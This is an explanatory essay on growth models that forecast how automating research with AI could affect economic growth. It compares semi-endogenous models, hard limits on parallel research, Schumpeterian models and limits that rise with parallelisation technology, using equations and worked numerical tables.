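# Hard limits on parallel research versus Schumpeterian models in forecasts of AI-driven growth

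## Growth models and the automation of research

Growth theory tries to explain why output per person rises over decades, and how fast. In the United States it has risen by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Artificial intelligence (AI) could break that pattern, because machines able to do research would speed up the work that produces new technology. Economists disagree about whether the whole economy would also grow faster, largely because they have long disagreed about why growth has been so steady. Some think that research can go only so fast, however many researchers work at once, so automating it would bring a limited but lasting gain. Others think that the rewards for innovating limit growth, in which case adding machine researchers might raise growth, leave it unchanged or even lower it. Forecasts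 usually start from a third view, that ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

### Goods, ideas and the research equation

A growth model is a small set of equations that describes an economy over time. One equation, the production function, gives the output the economy can produce from its labour and capital (machines, buildings, equipment). The others describe how these quantities change from year to year as people save part of their output and turn it into new capital, the population grows, and technology improves. As long as machines need people to work with them, capital alone cannot sustain growth, because it accumulates faster than labour and each additional machine adds less output. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the field revised in September 2025, the economists Trammell and Korinek (2023) therefore emphasize technology that makes labour more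 productive. The technology level, A, represents how much output a given amount of labour and capital can produce, and g_A is its growth rate. Older models assumed that g_A was constant, while the models relevant here make it depend on research.

Research differs from ordinary production because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a computer and a spreadsheet program. Equipping a million workers with computers requires building a million computers, but somebody has to write the program only once. An idea can therefore raise everyone's income at the same time, and income per person depends on the total stock of ideas rather than the number per person, as it does with computers.

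The same property makes research hard to scale up. A producer who doubles all the workers, machines and land used to make goods can at least double output by doing the same thing twice. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research has no such guarantee. Two teams that do the same work produce the same blueprint, and the second copy adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can find different useful things to do.

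The standard research equation puts these considerations into one line:

g_A = c × A^(−β) × S^λ

S is research effort, the number of human and machine researchers weighted by their productivity. The constant c sets the units. The crowding exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort rises by one per cent at a given moment. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers immediately makes technology advance only about 41 per cent faster, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The difficulty exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further progress gets harder as the technology level rises. If β is 1.5, once the technology level has doubled, the same researchers advance it at only about 35 per cent of the former rate.

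The exponent λ concerns many researchers working at the same time, while β concerns later researchers, who find the easy discoveries already made. Their ratio matters most in the long run. With the values just used, λ/β is one third, so keeping the growth rate constant requires eight times the research effort each time the technology level doubles (2^(β/λ) = 2³ = 8).

### Why more researchers have not meant faster growth

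The first models to explain growth by research, from around 1990, in effect set β to zero. In these models, a proportional improvement is as easy to find at a high level of technology as at a low one, so a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate. The models therefore predict that more researchers will produce faster growth, which economists call a scale effect. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the historical record, because research effort in rich countries grew greatly for more than a century without a large increase in growth rates.

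The number of transistors on a computer chip, for example, doubled about every two years from 1971 on, a steady growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Jones points out that if β had been zero and λ one, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. Similarly, research employment in the United States as a whole grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1981 and 2003, enough to double it, with no matching rise in productivity growth.

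Growth theorists have mainly answered in three ways.

Semi-endogenous models assume β is above zero, so ideas get harder to find and steady growth needs ever more research effort. The rising number of researchers roughly offsets the growing difficulty of their work, which keeps the growth rate steady.

Other theorists keep β at zero and impose a hard parallelisability constraint. Under this constraint, g_A rises with research effort but can never exceed a finite maximum, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. An economy already near that maximum gains very little from additional researchers.

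In Schumpeterian models, firms innovate to win profits that last only until the next innovation, so the faster innovations arrive, the less reason firms have to fund each one. In many of these models, a larger economy also spreads its research over more products, so research effort per product, and therefore the growth rate, stays the same.

The second and third answers both count as fully endogenous, meaning that constant research effort can sustain a constant growth rate. A ceiling on parallel research comes from the technology of research, and no policy or market could get round it without better tools, whereas Schumpeterian forces depend on incentives. The background paper for the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, part of which went to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for their theory of creative destruction, uses the term "business stealing" for one firm's advance at another's expense.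 In such an economy, faster growth may be feasible and still not happen, because nobody would profit from bringing it about. On the point about products, Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* starts from the same rich-country record and allows a bigger market to lead to more varied solutions to similar problems.

The three answers are hard to tell apart as accounts of the twentieth century, because theorists built each of them to reproduce a flat growth rate alongside rising research effort. Their predictions differ when research effort no longer depends on people.

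### When machines do the research

Research automation here means that machines can replace people in research, while producing goods still requires human labour. The semi-endogenous model provides the benchmark.

Start with human researchers who make up a constant share of the population. Research effort S then grows at the rate of the population, g_L. For g_A to stay constant, the drag from rising difficulty has to offset the push from more researchers exactly. Each year the drag lowers progress by β × g_A per cent and the push raises it by λ × g_L per cent. Setting the two equal gives the long-run growth rate:

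g_A = g_L × λ/β

Now let machines do the research. Research effort becomes proportional to the stock of capital, K, if a constant share of the machines goes to research. Capital in turn grows in line with output, and output is proportional to A × L, where L is the population, because making goods still takes people. So S is proportional to A × L. Putting this into the research equation, with a new constant k, gives:

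g_A = k × A^(−β) × (A × L)^λ = k × A^(λ−β) × L^λ

The technology level now appears twice, once as an obstacle and once as a help. Better technology still makes the next discovery harder, but it also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can afford more machine researchers. As long as λ is smaller than β the obstacle wins, and the same balancing of drag against push gives:

g_A = g_L × λ/(β − λ)

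Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/β is about one third for the economy as a whole. With that value, the long-run growth rate rises by half, from g_L/3 to g_L/2, because of a feedback loop that weakens with each round. One per cent more people means one per cent more research effort, which eventually yields a third of a per cent more technology. That raises output and the number of machine researchers by a third of a per cent, which adds another ninth of a per cent to technology. The next round adds a twenty-seventh, and so on, for a total of half a per cent.

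The growth added by automation is very sensitive to the ratio λ/β. At λ/β = 0.9, the same formulas imply that automation raises growth from 0.9 × g_L to 9 × g_L.

Jones reaches the benchmark by another route, which also covers partial automation. He sets λ to one and lets machines do a share α of research tasks, which makes long-run growth g_L/(β − α). With β at 3, the value that fits the aggregate figures when λ is one, growth is g_L/3 with no tasks automated, 0.4 × g_L with half automated, and g_L/2 with all automated. Jones has doubts about this part of the model. Microscopes, computers and DNA sequencing machines have been automating pieces of research for a century, yet growth in the United States did not speed up. Growth might have slowed without them, but nobody can observe that.

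With population growth of 1 per cent a year, the benchmark gives long-run growth of a third of a per cent for human researchers and half a per cent for machines, far below the roughly 2 per cent usual in the United States. The semi-endogenous explanation is that most past growth came from changes that cannot continue for ever. Jones (2021), in the working-paper version of *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, splits the 2 per cent roughly as follows: 0.5 percentage points from more schooling, 0.2 from a larger share of people in work, 0.7 from a larger share of people in research, 0.3 from better use of talent and resources, and only 0.3 from population growth. This rough calculation assumes the one-third ratio of long-run growth to population growth instead of testing it, but it shows why the model's long-run growth rate can be so far below growth in living memory. On these numbers,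 automating research alone would not in the long run restore even the growth of recent decades. With a constant population it would not sustain steady growth, because technology would keep improving but by smaller and smaller percentages.

The long run may be far off, though, and growth could speed up before then. Suppose the number of machine researchers per unit of output jumps tenfold, because chips get cheaper or firms move more of them into research. With λ/β at one third, the formula implies a technology level about three times as high as it would otherwise have been. The long-run growth rate stays the same, but the economy grows faster while it moves to the higher level. Trammell and Korinek think this burst could be large. They estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual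 researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and that this capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

The length of a burst depends on β itself as well as on the ratio. Jones calculates that, without automated research, an economy slowing from 4 per cent growth towards 1 per cent would complete half of the slowdown in 7 years if β is 3 and in 112 years if β is 0.2. Automation should lengthen these times because it reduces the net drag on progress from β to β − λ.

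All of this assumes that λ and β keep the values they had when people did the research. Trammell and Korinek give reasons to doubt that. A human research force can grow only by adding people, who exchange information slowly, whereas a machine research force can also grow by building larger and better-connected systems, which may suffer less from crowding. Machines might also consider combinations of ideas too large for any one person to keep in mind, which would slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find. A higher λ or a lower β would move the economy closer to the point where the benchmark formula no longer holds.

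### Steady, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

That point is λ = β, where the formula's denominator is zero. The growth rate then has to come from the equation before it, g_A = k × A^(λ−β) × L^λ.

If λ equals β, the technology level drops out of the right-hand side. With a constant population, g_A is constant, so technology grows at a steady rate. With a growing population, g_A rises exponentially. If λ exceeds β, each advance speeds up the next, and growth accelerates even without population growth.

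Steady, or exponential, growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. In double-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises exponentially but is finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing intervened. The table shows one example of each, all starting from a technology level of 1 and a growth rate of 2 per cent a year. In the double-exponential example, the growth rate rises by 2 per cent of itself each year. In the hyperbolic example, it is proportional to the technology level (λ − β = 1, with a constant population). The figures in brackets are the continuously compounded growth rates in that year.

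| Year | Steady | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 25 | 1.6 (2%) | 1.9 (3.3%) | 2 (4%) |
| 40 | 2.2 (2%) | 3.4 (4.5%) | 5 (10%) |
| 49 | 2.7 (2%) | 5.3 (5.3%) | 50 (100%) |
| 100 | 7.4 (2%) | 595 (14.8%) | infinite since year 50 |

The two accelerating paths are hard to tell apart for the first 25 years, especially in a real economy with ordinary booms and slumps, but they later diverge widely. On the hyperbolic path, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, and these shrinking intervals add up to 50 years. In general, the path reaches infinity after 1/((λ − β) × g) years, where g is the starting growth rate, so halving the gap between λ and β delays this from year 50 to year 100.

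No economy will produce infinite output. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, the longer first version of their review, Trammell and Korinek (2020) treat the hyperbolic case as describing growth for a while, until land, energy or something else that has not mattered much so far limits it, which is still a drastic forecast.

### Two results to explain

The 2025 revision of the review ends with a table of what automation does to long-run growth in each kind of model. For research automation its entries are these:

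| Model | Effect on long-run growth |
|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous, λ below β | + (a higher growth rate) |
| Semi-endogenous, λ equal to β | Double-exponential |
| Semi-endogenous, λ above β | Hyperbolic |
| Hard parallelisability constraint | + (a higher growth rate) |
| Schumpeterian | Ambiguous |

Trammell and Korinek label the first three rows weak, intermediate and strong feedback. In a footnote, they define these by whether λ/(λ − β) is below, equal to or above one. This is apparently a misprint, since that ratio can equal one only when β is zero. The thresholds used here come from their main text, which compares λ with β. The double-exponential entry also assumes a growing population.

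The derivation above accounts for the first three rows. The last two need a separate explanation because neither follows from changing the numbers in the same equation. The plus sign for the hard parallelisability constraint has a different meaning from the one in the first row. In the semi-endogenous model with λ below β, the higher growth rate is a multiple of population growth, so it falls to zero if the population stops growing. Under a hard constraint, growth can continue with a constant population, and automation can raise it towards the maximum but never past it, however many machines there are.

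The Schumpeterian case is stranger, because automating research may leave growth unchanged or even slow it. Trammell and Korinek observe that many Schumpeterian models already treat capital as the only input to research. In that sense, research in these models was already automated decades ago, and they still produced steady growth.

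## A fixed limit on how fast research can go

The plus sign beside the hard parallelisability constraint comes from a simpler research equation than the standard one:

g_A = f(S)

Here f is a function that rises with research effort but never exceeds a finite maximum, f_max. It replaces S^λ, which would rise without limit. Trammell and Korinek, who present the constraint in this form, do not specify the exact shape of f. The technology level no longer appears on the right-hand side, which amounts to setting β to zero.

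### What automation adds

If the population is constant and people do the research, S is constant, and technology grows at the constant rate f(S). Once machines do the research, S is proportional to A × L, as in the benchmark, so better technology again allows for more machine researchers. Here, though, each increase in S raises f(S) by less, and growth rises towards f_max and stays close to it. Growth does not slow as technology advances, because A itself does not appear in the equation.

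If f(S) = 3% × S/(S + 1), and S is measured in units where today's research effort is 2, growth today is 3% × 2/3, or 2 per cent a year, and f_max is 3 per cent. Ten times the effort raises growth to 3% × 20/21, or 2.86 per cent, and a thousand times the effort raises it to just under 3 per cent.

At 2 per cent growth, output after 30 years is 1.82 times today's. With ten times the research effort it is 2.36 times today's, 29 per cent higher than at 2 per cent growth. With a thousand times the effort it is 2.46 times today's, 35 per cent higher than at 2 per cent growth. Going from ten to a thousand times the effort therefore raises output by only about 4 per cent, before counting the cost of the machines. These figures hold research effort constant after the initial jump. If the number of machine researchers keeps growing with the economy, the 29 per cent gain becomes 31 per cent.

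Most of that gain comes from the tenfold jump in research effort. If machines instead took over research at today's level of effort, and the number of machines then grew in line with output, growth would take about 92 years to reach the 2.86 per cent that the jump produces immediately.

All this assumes a constant population. If the population grows, so does the number of human researchers, and the economy approaches f_max even without automation. The next table compares the two cases, with no initial jump in research effort.

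| Population | Researchers | Growth today | After 30 years | After 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | People | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Constant | Machines | 2% | 2.38% | 2.89% | 3% |
| Growing 1% a year | People | 2% | 2.19% | 2.53% | 3% |
| Growing 1% a year | Machines | 2% | 2.53% | 2.96% | 3% |

Trammell and Korinek describe both cases, but their plus sign stands for a higher long-run growth rate, which strictly applies only when the population is constant. With a growing population, automation gets the economy to the same growth rate sooner. Technology ends up permanently more advanced, in this example at about 2.4 times the level human researchers would have reached by the same date. A tenfold jump in research effort at the start raises that to about 3.3 times. Even unlimited effort from the first day could not raise it above 3.4 times, the ratio if growth went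 straight to 3 per cent.

Whether the population is constant or growing matters over centuries but makes little difference to a forecast of the next few decades. After 30 years, automation has added 0.38 percentage points to growth with a constant population and 0.34 with a growing one.

How close the economy already is to the maximum matters much more. The example puts it at two thirds of the maximum, which makes the arithmetic easy but fits the past badly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses the standard research equation for a forecast, cites Bloom and colleagues' figure that research effort grew by an average of 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015. That compounds to a roughly 36-fold increase. With research effort that much lower in 1930, the example would put growth then at 0.16 per cent a year.

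A function of this shape produces a nearly flat growth rate only if the economy has been close to the maximum all along. If the 36-fold increase raised growth by no more than a tenth of its initial rate, and growth today is 2 per cent, then f_max is at most about 2.01 per cent. Automating research would then add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to growth. The better a fixed limit explains past growth on its own, the less automation can raise growth under it. A forecast of 3 per cent therefore requires that something else also held growth back. Trammell suspects that a lack of researchers and other research inputs has usually been the tighter limit. If he is right, the maximum could be well above 2 per cent, but it would not explain why growth has been so steady.

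### A maximum is different from diminishing returns

It is tempting to think that a crowding exponent below one already covers the problem of parallel research, and for small changes it does.

In the example, a 1 per cent rise in research effort from today's level speeds up progress by about a third of a per cent. Somebody who measured the crowding exponent today would therefore get one third, exactly as in a standard model with λ fixed at that value. The two models diverge when research effort rises a lot:

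| Research effort relative to today | Growth with a 3% maximum | Growth with λ fixed at one third |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2.06% | 2.06% |
| 2 times | 2.40% | 2.52% |
| 10 times | 2.86% | 4.31% |
| 1,000 times | 3.00% | 20% |

If λ is fixed, however low, enough researchers can produce any growth rate. With a hard maximum, the effective crowding exponent shrinks as the number of researchers grows. In this example it is 1/(S + 1), so it falls from one third today to about 1/21 with ten times the effort and 1/2,001 with a thousand times. An estimate of λ from ordinary years, when research effort changes by a few per cent, provides almost no evidence about which column is right.

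Forecasts of very fast growth depend on the right-hand column or something like it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a decade-long surge in machine research, with β at 3.1 and λ at one. It finds that technology would end the decade at around 50 times its initial level, or more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. That requires average growth of about 39 per cent a year. With f_max at 3 per cent, technology could rise by at most 35 per cent over the decade, however large the surge.

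A hard maximum is also easy to confuse with the limit that arises when machines can do only part of the work. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, explains this second limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If machines speed up a share s of the work without limit and leave the rest unchanged, the whole job can go at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Speeding up 40 per cent of the work 90-fold makes the whole job only about 65 per cent faster, and speeding up that part infinitely would make it only 67 per cent faster.

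This limit rises as machines learn to do more. The greatest possible speed-up is 1.67 times at s = 0.4, 10 times at 0.9, and 100 times at 0.99. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds the same idea into a model of automated AI research. In the model, more capable systems raise the limit on research capacity by taking over tasks that only people could do, and more efficient systems supply the automated labour needed to approach that limit.

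In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes hyperbolic and reaches a singularity, the date at which it would be infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. A hard limit on parallel research would prevent it even if every task were automated, because it restricts how many researchers, human or machine, can usefully work at the same time.

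### Why experiments might set a maximum

The main argument for a maximum speed is that some research steps have to wait for others. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory trying to make each robot more quickly or cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, and probably repeat this several times before productivity improved much.

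Such rounds could limit how fast productivity grows. Suppose a round takes at least six months and the best possible change in one round raises productivity by 1.5 per cent. Two rounds a year then give at most about 3 per cent growth. A thousand extra teams can test a thousand extra designs in each round, making it more likely that someone finds the best change, but they cannot fit a third round into the year.

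The result depends on the second assumption in that example, that there is a largest possible improvement per round. Suppose instead that gains from untried designs vary at random around an average of 0.2 per cent, with a long tail of rare larger gains (an exponential distribution). The best of ten designs then brings 0.6 per cent on average, the best of a thousand 1.5 per cent and the best of a million 2.9 per cent. The number of rounds is still fixed, but growth has no maximum, because testing more designs always raises the expected gain per round. Returns diminish steeply, since each thousandfold increase in designs adds only about 1.4 percentage points per round.

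The model in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, which Trammell and Korinek cite as a very rough precedent for the constraint, is of this second kind. In that model, the cost of an improvement rises exponentially with its size. Trammell's forum post *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* gives the resulting rate of progress as roughly log(log(researchers)). By that formula, going from ten million researchers to a hundred trillion would raise the rate by about a quarter, which for forecasting is nearly equivalent to a fixed maximum.

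AI research has many steps that must happen in order. A training run, in which a model learns from data over weeks or months, consists largely of computations that need the results of earlier ones. Trammell notes that more chips allow more runs at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which treats a very fast acceleration as a serious possibility, also lists long training runs among the things that could slow it down.

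*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) uses complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, to define problems that need a chain of dependent steps and can't be split efficiently among many processors. The paper places some mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making in this class. This makes it plausible that parts of research are hard to do in parallel, but it doesn't follow that research as a whole is, because a field usually has many open problems and researchers can work on different chains at the same time.

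*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and argues that insight itself is serial. On this view, more AI agents can share out routine work, such as tuning settings or optimising code, but they do not speed up the discovery of new architectures or theories. Faster agents would speed it up, because an AI system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could do a year of serial thinking in a few days.

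Counting such a system simply as a hundred researchers ignores its main advantage, which is speed. Adding a hundred researchers raises S but doesn't change f_max, whereas a faster researcher shortens the rounds, and halving the length of every round doubles f_max. The prediction of a limited gain therefore assumes that automation mostly adds researchers and leaves the speed of thought, experiments and tools much as before. That is a strong assumption about machines, and it becomes stronger if better technology keeps raising the limit. Physical experiments give some reason to keep it, since a crop trial or a metal corrosion study does not finish sooner because the person or machine reading the results thinks faster.

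The factory example also doesn't establish how high the limit is. It is a convincing argument that productivity cannot double in ten minutes, but that is compatible with technology doubling every year. The need for serial experiments can justify some finite f_max without justifying one near 3 per cent. If f_max were 100 per cent a year, the equation would still rule out infinite growth, but the limit would hardly be noticeable over the next few decades.

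### What happens if ideas get harder to find

The derivation so far has kept β at zero. Putting rising difficulty back into the equation gives

g_A = A^(−β) × f(S)

The highest growth rate that research can reach is now A^(−β) × f_max, and it falls every time technology advances. More researchers cannot offset this drag for ever, as they can in the semi-endogenous model, because f(S) levels off. Even with unlimited research effort, starting from a technology level of 1, growth after t years is

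g_A = f_max/(1 + β × f_max × t)

which fades towards zero. It halves after 1/(β × f_max) years. With f_max at 3 per cent and β at 3.1, the value in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that takes about 11 years, and after a century growth is 0.3 per cent. That value of β comes with λ at one, so it cannot be a good estimate for an economy with a hard maximum, but any value above zero leads to the same end more slowly.

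If ideas get harder to find and parallel research also has a fixed limit, the two explanations of steady growth together imply that the economy will eventually stagnate, even if the population and the number of machines grow without end. Automating research would still speed up growth, but only temporarily. If β were below zero, each advance would make the next one easier, and growth would accelerate. The lasting gain in the review's table requires β to be exactly zero.

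Economists call this a knife-edge condition, because the result changes if the number moves slightly either way. A reader of Trammell's forum post objected to fully endogenous growth models because such a special case seems unlikely to be true. The objection seems right about the infinite future, but it has less force over the horizon of most forecasts. With β at 0.1, growth at the maximum takes 333 years to halve, and with β at 0.03 it takes more than a thousand. For a forecast of the next 50 years, β only needs to be small, rather than exactly zero.

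Even a small β needs some justification, though. The traditional justification is that researchers inherit the knowledge of everyone before them. Today's engineer starts from a better engine than her grandfather did, and the same effort might again improve it by 1 per cent, which is a larger absolute gain. *Growth Without Scale Effects* describes this as the standard assumption in models of innovation, and explains that the economist Paul Romer introduced proportional inheritance of knowledge to prevent growth from dying out, as it had in some early models. Alwyn Young makes the same assumption about product quality, and notes that growth in a model like his would stop if the inheritance were too weak.

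Theorists set β to zero because they wanted their models to produce continued growth. Growth has continued for the past two centuries, so this is not an unreasonable way to choose a model, but it gives little independent evidence that β is zero. There is no obvious reason why better tools and inherited knowledge should exactly offset the loss of the easy discoveries.

Studies such as the one on computer chips find that improving a given product gets harder, which looks like direct evidence against β = 0. Trammell's post relays a reply from Philippe Aghion and colleagues that when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. For example, shipbuilders who could no longer make sailing ships much faster could turn to steam. Difficulty would then rise within each product but stay roughly constant across the economy. This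 could work, but steady growth would then depend on a continuing supply of new products, and the equation g_A = f(S) does not explain where they come from.

Another possibility is that β is low but the usual estimates do not show it. Bloom and colleagues' figure of one third is for the ratio λ/β, and Trammell and Korinek point out that the two exponents could both be high or both be low. If crowding is so severe that λ is only 0.02, a ratio of one third puts β at 0.06, and difficulty would then rise slowly enough for growth at a 3 per cent maximum to last for centuries.

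That rescue works only if crowding is so severe. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) calls severely diminishing returns to research "empirically questionable" and adds that assuming them almost rules out scale effects from the start. The assumption therefore does little to explain why a larger research force has not produced faster growth.

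## When better technology raises the limit

A fixed maximum assumes that researchers will never get better at working side by side. Trammell and Korinek relax that assumption by letting the maximum depend on the technology level:

g_A = h(A) × f(K)

K is the capital used for research, mainly the computers that run machine researchers, and f still levels off at f_max. At any given moment, no amount of capital can push growth above h(A) × f_max. But if h rises with A, each advance raises the maximum for the next one. The equation for ideas that get harder to find is the special case h(A) = A^(−β), in which the maximum falls as A grows. In general, better tools raise h by letting more researchers work at once, while the increasing difficulty of the remaining discoveries lowers it.

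Trammell and Korinek give two reasons why h might rise. Machines may lose less than people do when they divide up research, and better hardware may shrink the loss over time. They point to the 2009 discovery that graphics chips could do much of AI's computation in parallel, and to the larger chips that have since extended this. Those advances let one AI system use more computation at once, which is a different problem from getting a thousand researchers to work together usefully.

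They write that today we can only speculate about the shape of h, but the shape matters a great deal. Suppose there are enough machine researchers to keep growth at its maximum, and that this maximum is 3 per cent a year today, when the technology level A is 1. If the maximum is proportional to A^e, growth becomes infinite after 1/(e × 0.03) years. The table adds a case in which the maximum rises with the logarithm of A.

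| Maximum growth rate | After 30 years | After 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (e = 0) | 3% | 3% | Steady |
| 3% × A^0.2 | 3.7% | 7.5% | Infinite after 167 years |
| 3% × (1 + ln A) | 7.4% | 60% | Double-exponential, never infinite |
| 3% × A (e = 1) | 30% | – | Infinite after 33 years |

With e at 0.2, doubling the technology level raises the limit by only 15 per cent, and for the first 30 years this path would be hard to distinguish from steady growth. The logarithmic path never reaches infinity, but its growth rate is higher until about a year before the A^0.2 path becomes infinite. This is because 1 per cent more technology at first raises the logarithmic limit by 1 per cent, but the A^0.2 limit by only 0.2 per cent. So for a forecast of the next few decades, how steeply the limit rises with technology now matters more than whether the path would eventually reach infinity.

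The function h could also level off. If better tools can raise the maximum from 3 to 10 per cent and no further, growth accelerates for a while and then settles at 10 per cent.

### Parallelisation technology

In a 2026 article, Trammell explains that the limit might move with changes in what he calls parallelisation technology, the tools and methods that determine how much research effort can be useful at once. In his robot factory example, an accurate simulator of the production line would be such a technology, because engineers could test many changes at the same time without stopping the line. In AI research, his example is agent teams, a system the AI company Anthropic developed to coordinate many AI agents on one project.

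Effective research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that parallelisation technology can absorb. If there are ten million machine researchers but the tools can coordinate only two million, effective effort is two million. Another ten million researchers would add nothing until the tools improved.

The article states this in words. Writing P for the amount of effort that parallelisation technology can absorb, an equation that fits the description is:

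g_A = c × A^(−β) × min(S, P)^λ

As long as S is below P, this is the standard research equation. Once S exceeds P, only improvements in P can offset the rising difficulty of research.

Suppose that S rises in proportion to A, as it does in the benchmark economy with a constant population and when better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Let λ be 1 and β be 0.5, so that growth would be hyperbolic without a limit. Each time technology doubles, a given research effort advances it at only 71 per cent of the former rate, but the number of researchers also doubles, so growth rises to 1.41 times its former rate. The table shows what happens if S and P start equal, growth starts at 3 per cent, and P improves at different speeds.

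| Rise in P when technology doubles | Change in growth rate per doubling | Growth after 30 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | × 1.41 | 5.5% | Infinite after 67 years |
| 1.62 times | × 1.15 | 3.7% | Infinite after 167 years |
| 1.41 times | × 1 | 3% | Steady |
| 1.23 times | × 0.87 | 2.5% | Fades towards zero |

Trammell distinguishes three cases, which correspond to the top three rows. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort, the limit never binds and the conventional forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but does not make growth accelerate indefinitely.

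The comparison with the technological frontier works only if technology is measured on a scale where each doubling of A requires twice the effective effort to keep growth constant. On any other scale, growth explodes only if P rises faster than A^(β/λ), which is A^0.5 in the example.

The higher but steady growth rate comes from using spare research capacity. If human researchers supply only half the effort that today's tools could absorb, and λ is 1, automation can double the growth rate by supplying the other half. After that, additional machines make no difference by themselves.

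Steady growth also requires P to rise at exactly the right speed, just as it requires β to be exactly 0 under a fixed limit. If P rises any more slowly, as in the bottom row, growth eventually fades, a possibility that Trammell's three cases leave out. This precision matters little over 30 years, since the bottom row and the 1.62 row differ by only about one percentage point. A forecaster who expects P to rise at roughly the threshold speed can predict fairly steady growth for a generation without knowing whether growth will eventually rise or fall.

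### Why more agents may not help

One source of the limit is the serial depth of experiments, meaning the steps that have to happen in order. No company could have enough chips to avoid this by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Trammell points out that even if each parameter (adjustable number) in a model could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. This rules out perfectly parallel research, but no laboratory would need to test every possible model, so the argument gives little indication of where the practical limit lies.

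The other source is coordination. A million AI researchers have to make plans that do not overlap, learn from one another's results, spread out across the promising directions and fit their work together. Machines have advantages here because a new copy of an AI system can start with everything the existing copies know, and copies can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects the switch from human to machine researchers to bring a large one-time jump in the number that can usefully work together.

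He adds that even a large jump is finite. A thousandfold jump is about ten doublings. If the number of machine researchers doubled every ten months, as the research capacity of Nvidia's chips has been doing, they would use up the jump in a little over eight years, or sooner in an actual intelligence explosion. Even so, it could last through the whole period that many forecasts cover.

Copying also has a drawback, because identical systems tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI systems are much less varied than a human team of the same size. But he expects that developers will be able to make them more varied than people, because artificial networks are easier to reshape than brains.

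If AI systems were more varied, more of them could work together. Other improvements, such as faster chips, would speed up research even if that number stayed the same. If insight is serial, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* argues, faster chips could make progress look very fast to people, even though each new idea would still take as many steps of thought as before.

Individual AI systems could also become more able. A researcher with better judgement about which experiments to run gets more out of each one, and AI systems might improve their judgement much faster than people can. The standard research equation handles this badly because it treats greater ability as equivalent to having more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development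 of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. However, its own model cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, because it counts being better than people at a task only as a gain in efficiency.

If progress depends on researchers' ability rather than their number, it could accelerate even under a tight limit on parallel research. Even if doubling a thousand AI agents to two thousand wouldn't help, the original thousand could still become better researchers. Trammell acknowledges this and confines his argument to growth in the number of researchers, which most models of AI improving itself rely on.

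### The time around the loop

Trammell's equation still allows infinite growth if P improves fast enough. In the equation, technology improves continuously, so each advance immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can contribute to research. Toby Ord (2026) accounts for this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He defines the generation time as the time between one improvement and the next one it makes possible.

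Ord illustrates its role with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

What makes this possible is the shrinking time per doubling. If every round took at least a month, only 48 rounds would fit into four years, and each could add only a finite amount. The total would be finite, however large the individual gains. Ord states the general result as a theorem with two conditions. Technology reaches infinity at a finite date, which he calls singular growth, if and only if:

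- the durations of all the rounds add up to a finite time
- the gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite amount

The generation time must shrink fast enough that all the rounds together take a finite time. Rounds lasting 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years. Rounds lasting 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite total duration, even though their length also approaches zero. If the rounds shorten fast enough, the gains can be modest. Adding the same fixed amount in each round is sufficient, and so is adding 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because neither series has a finite total.

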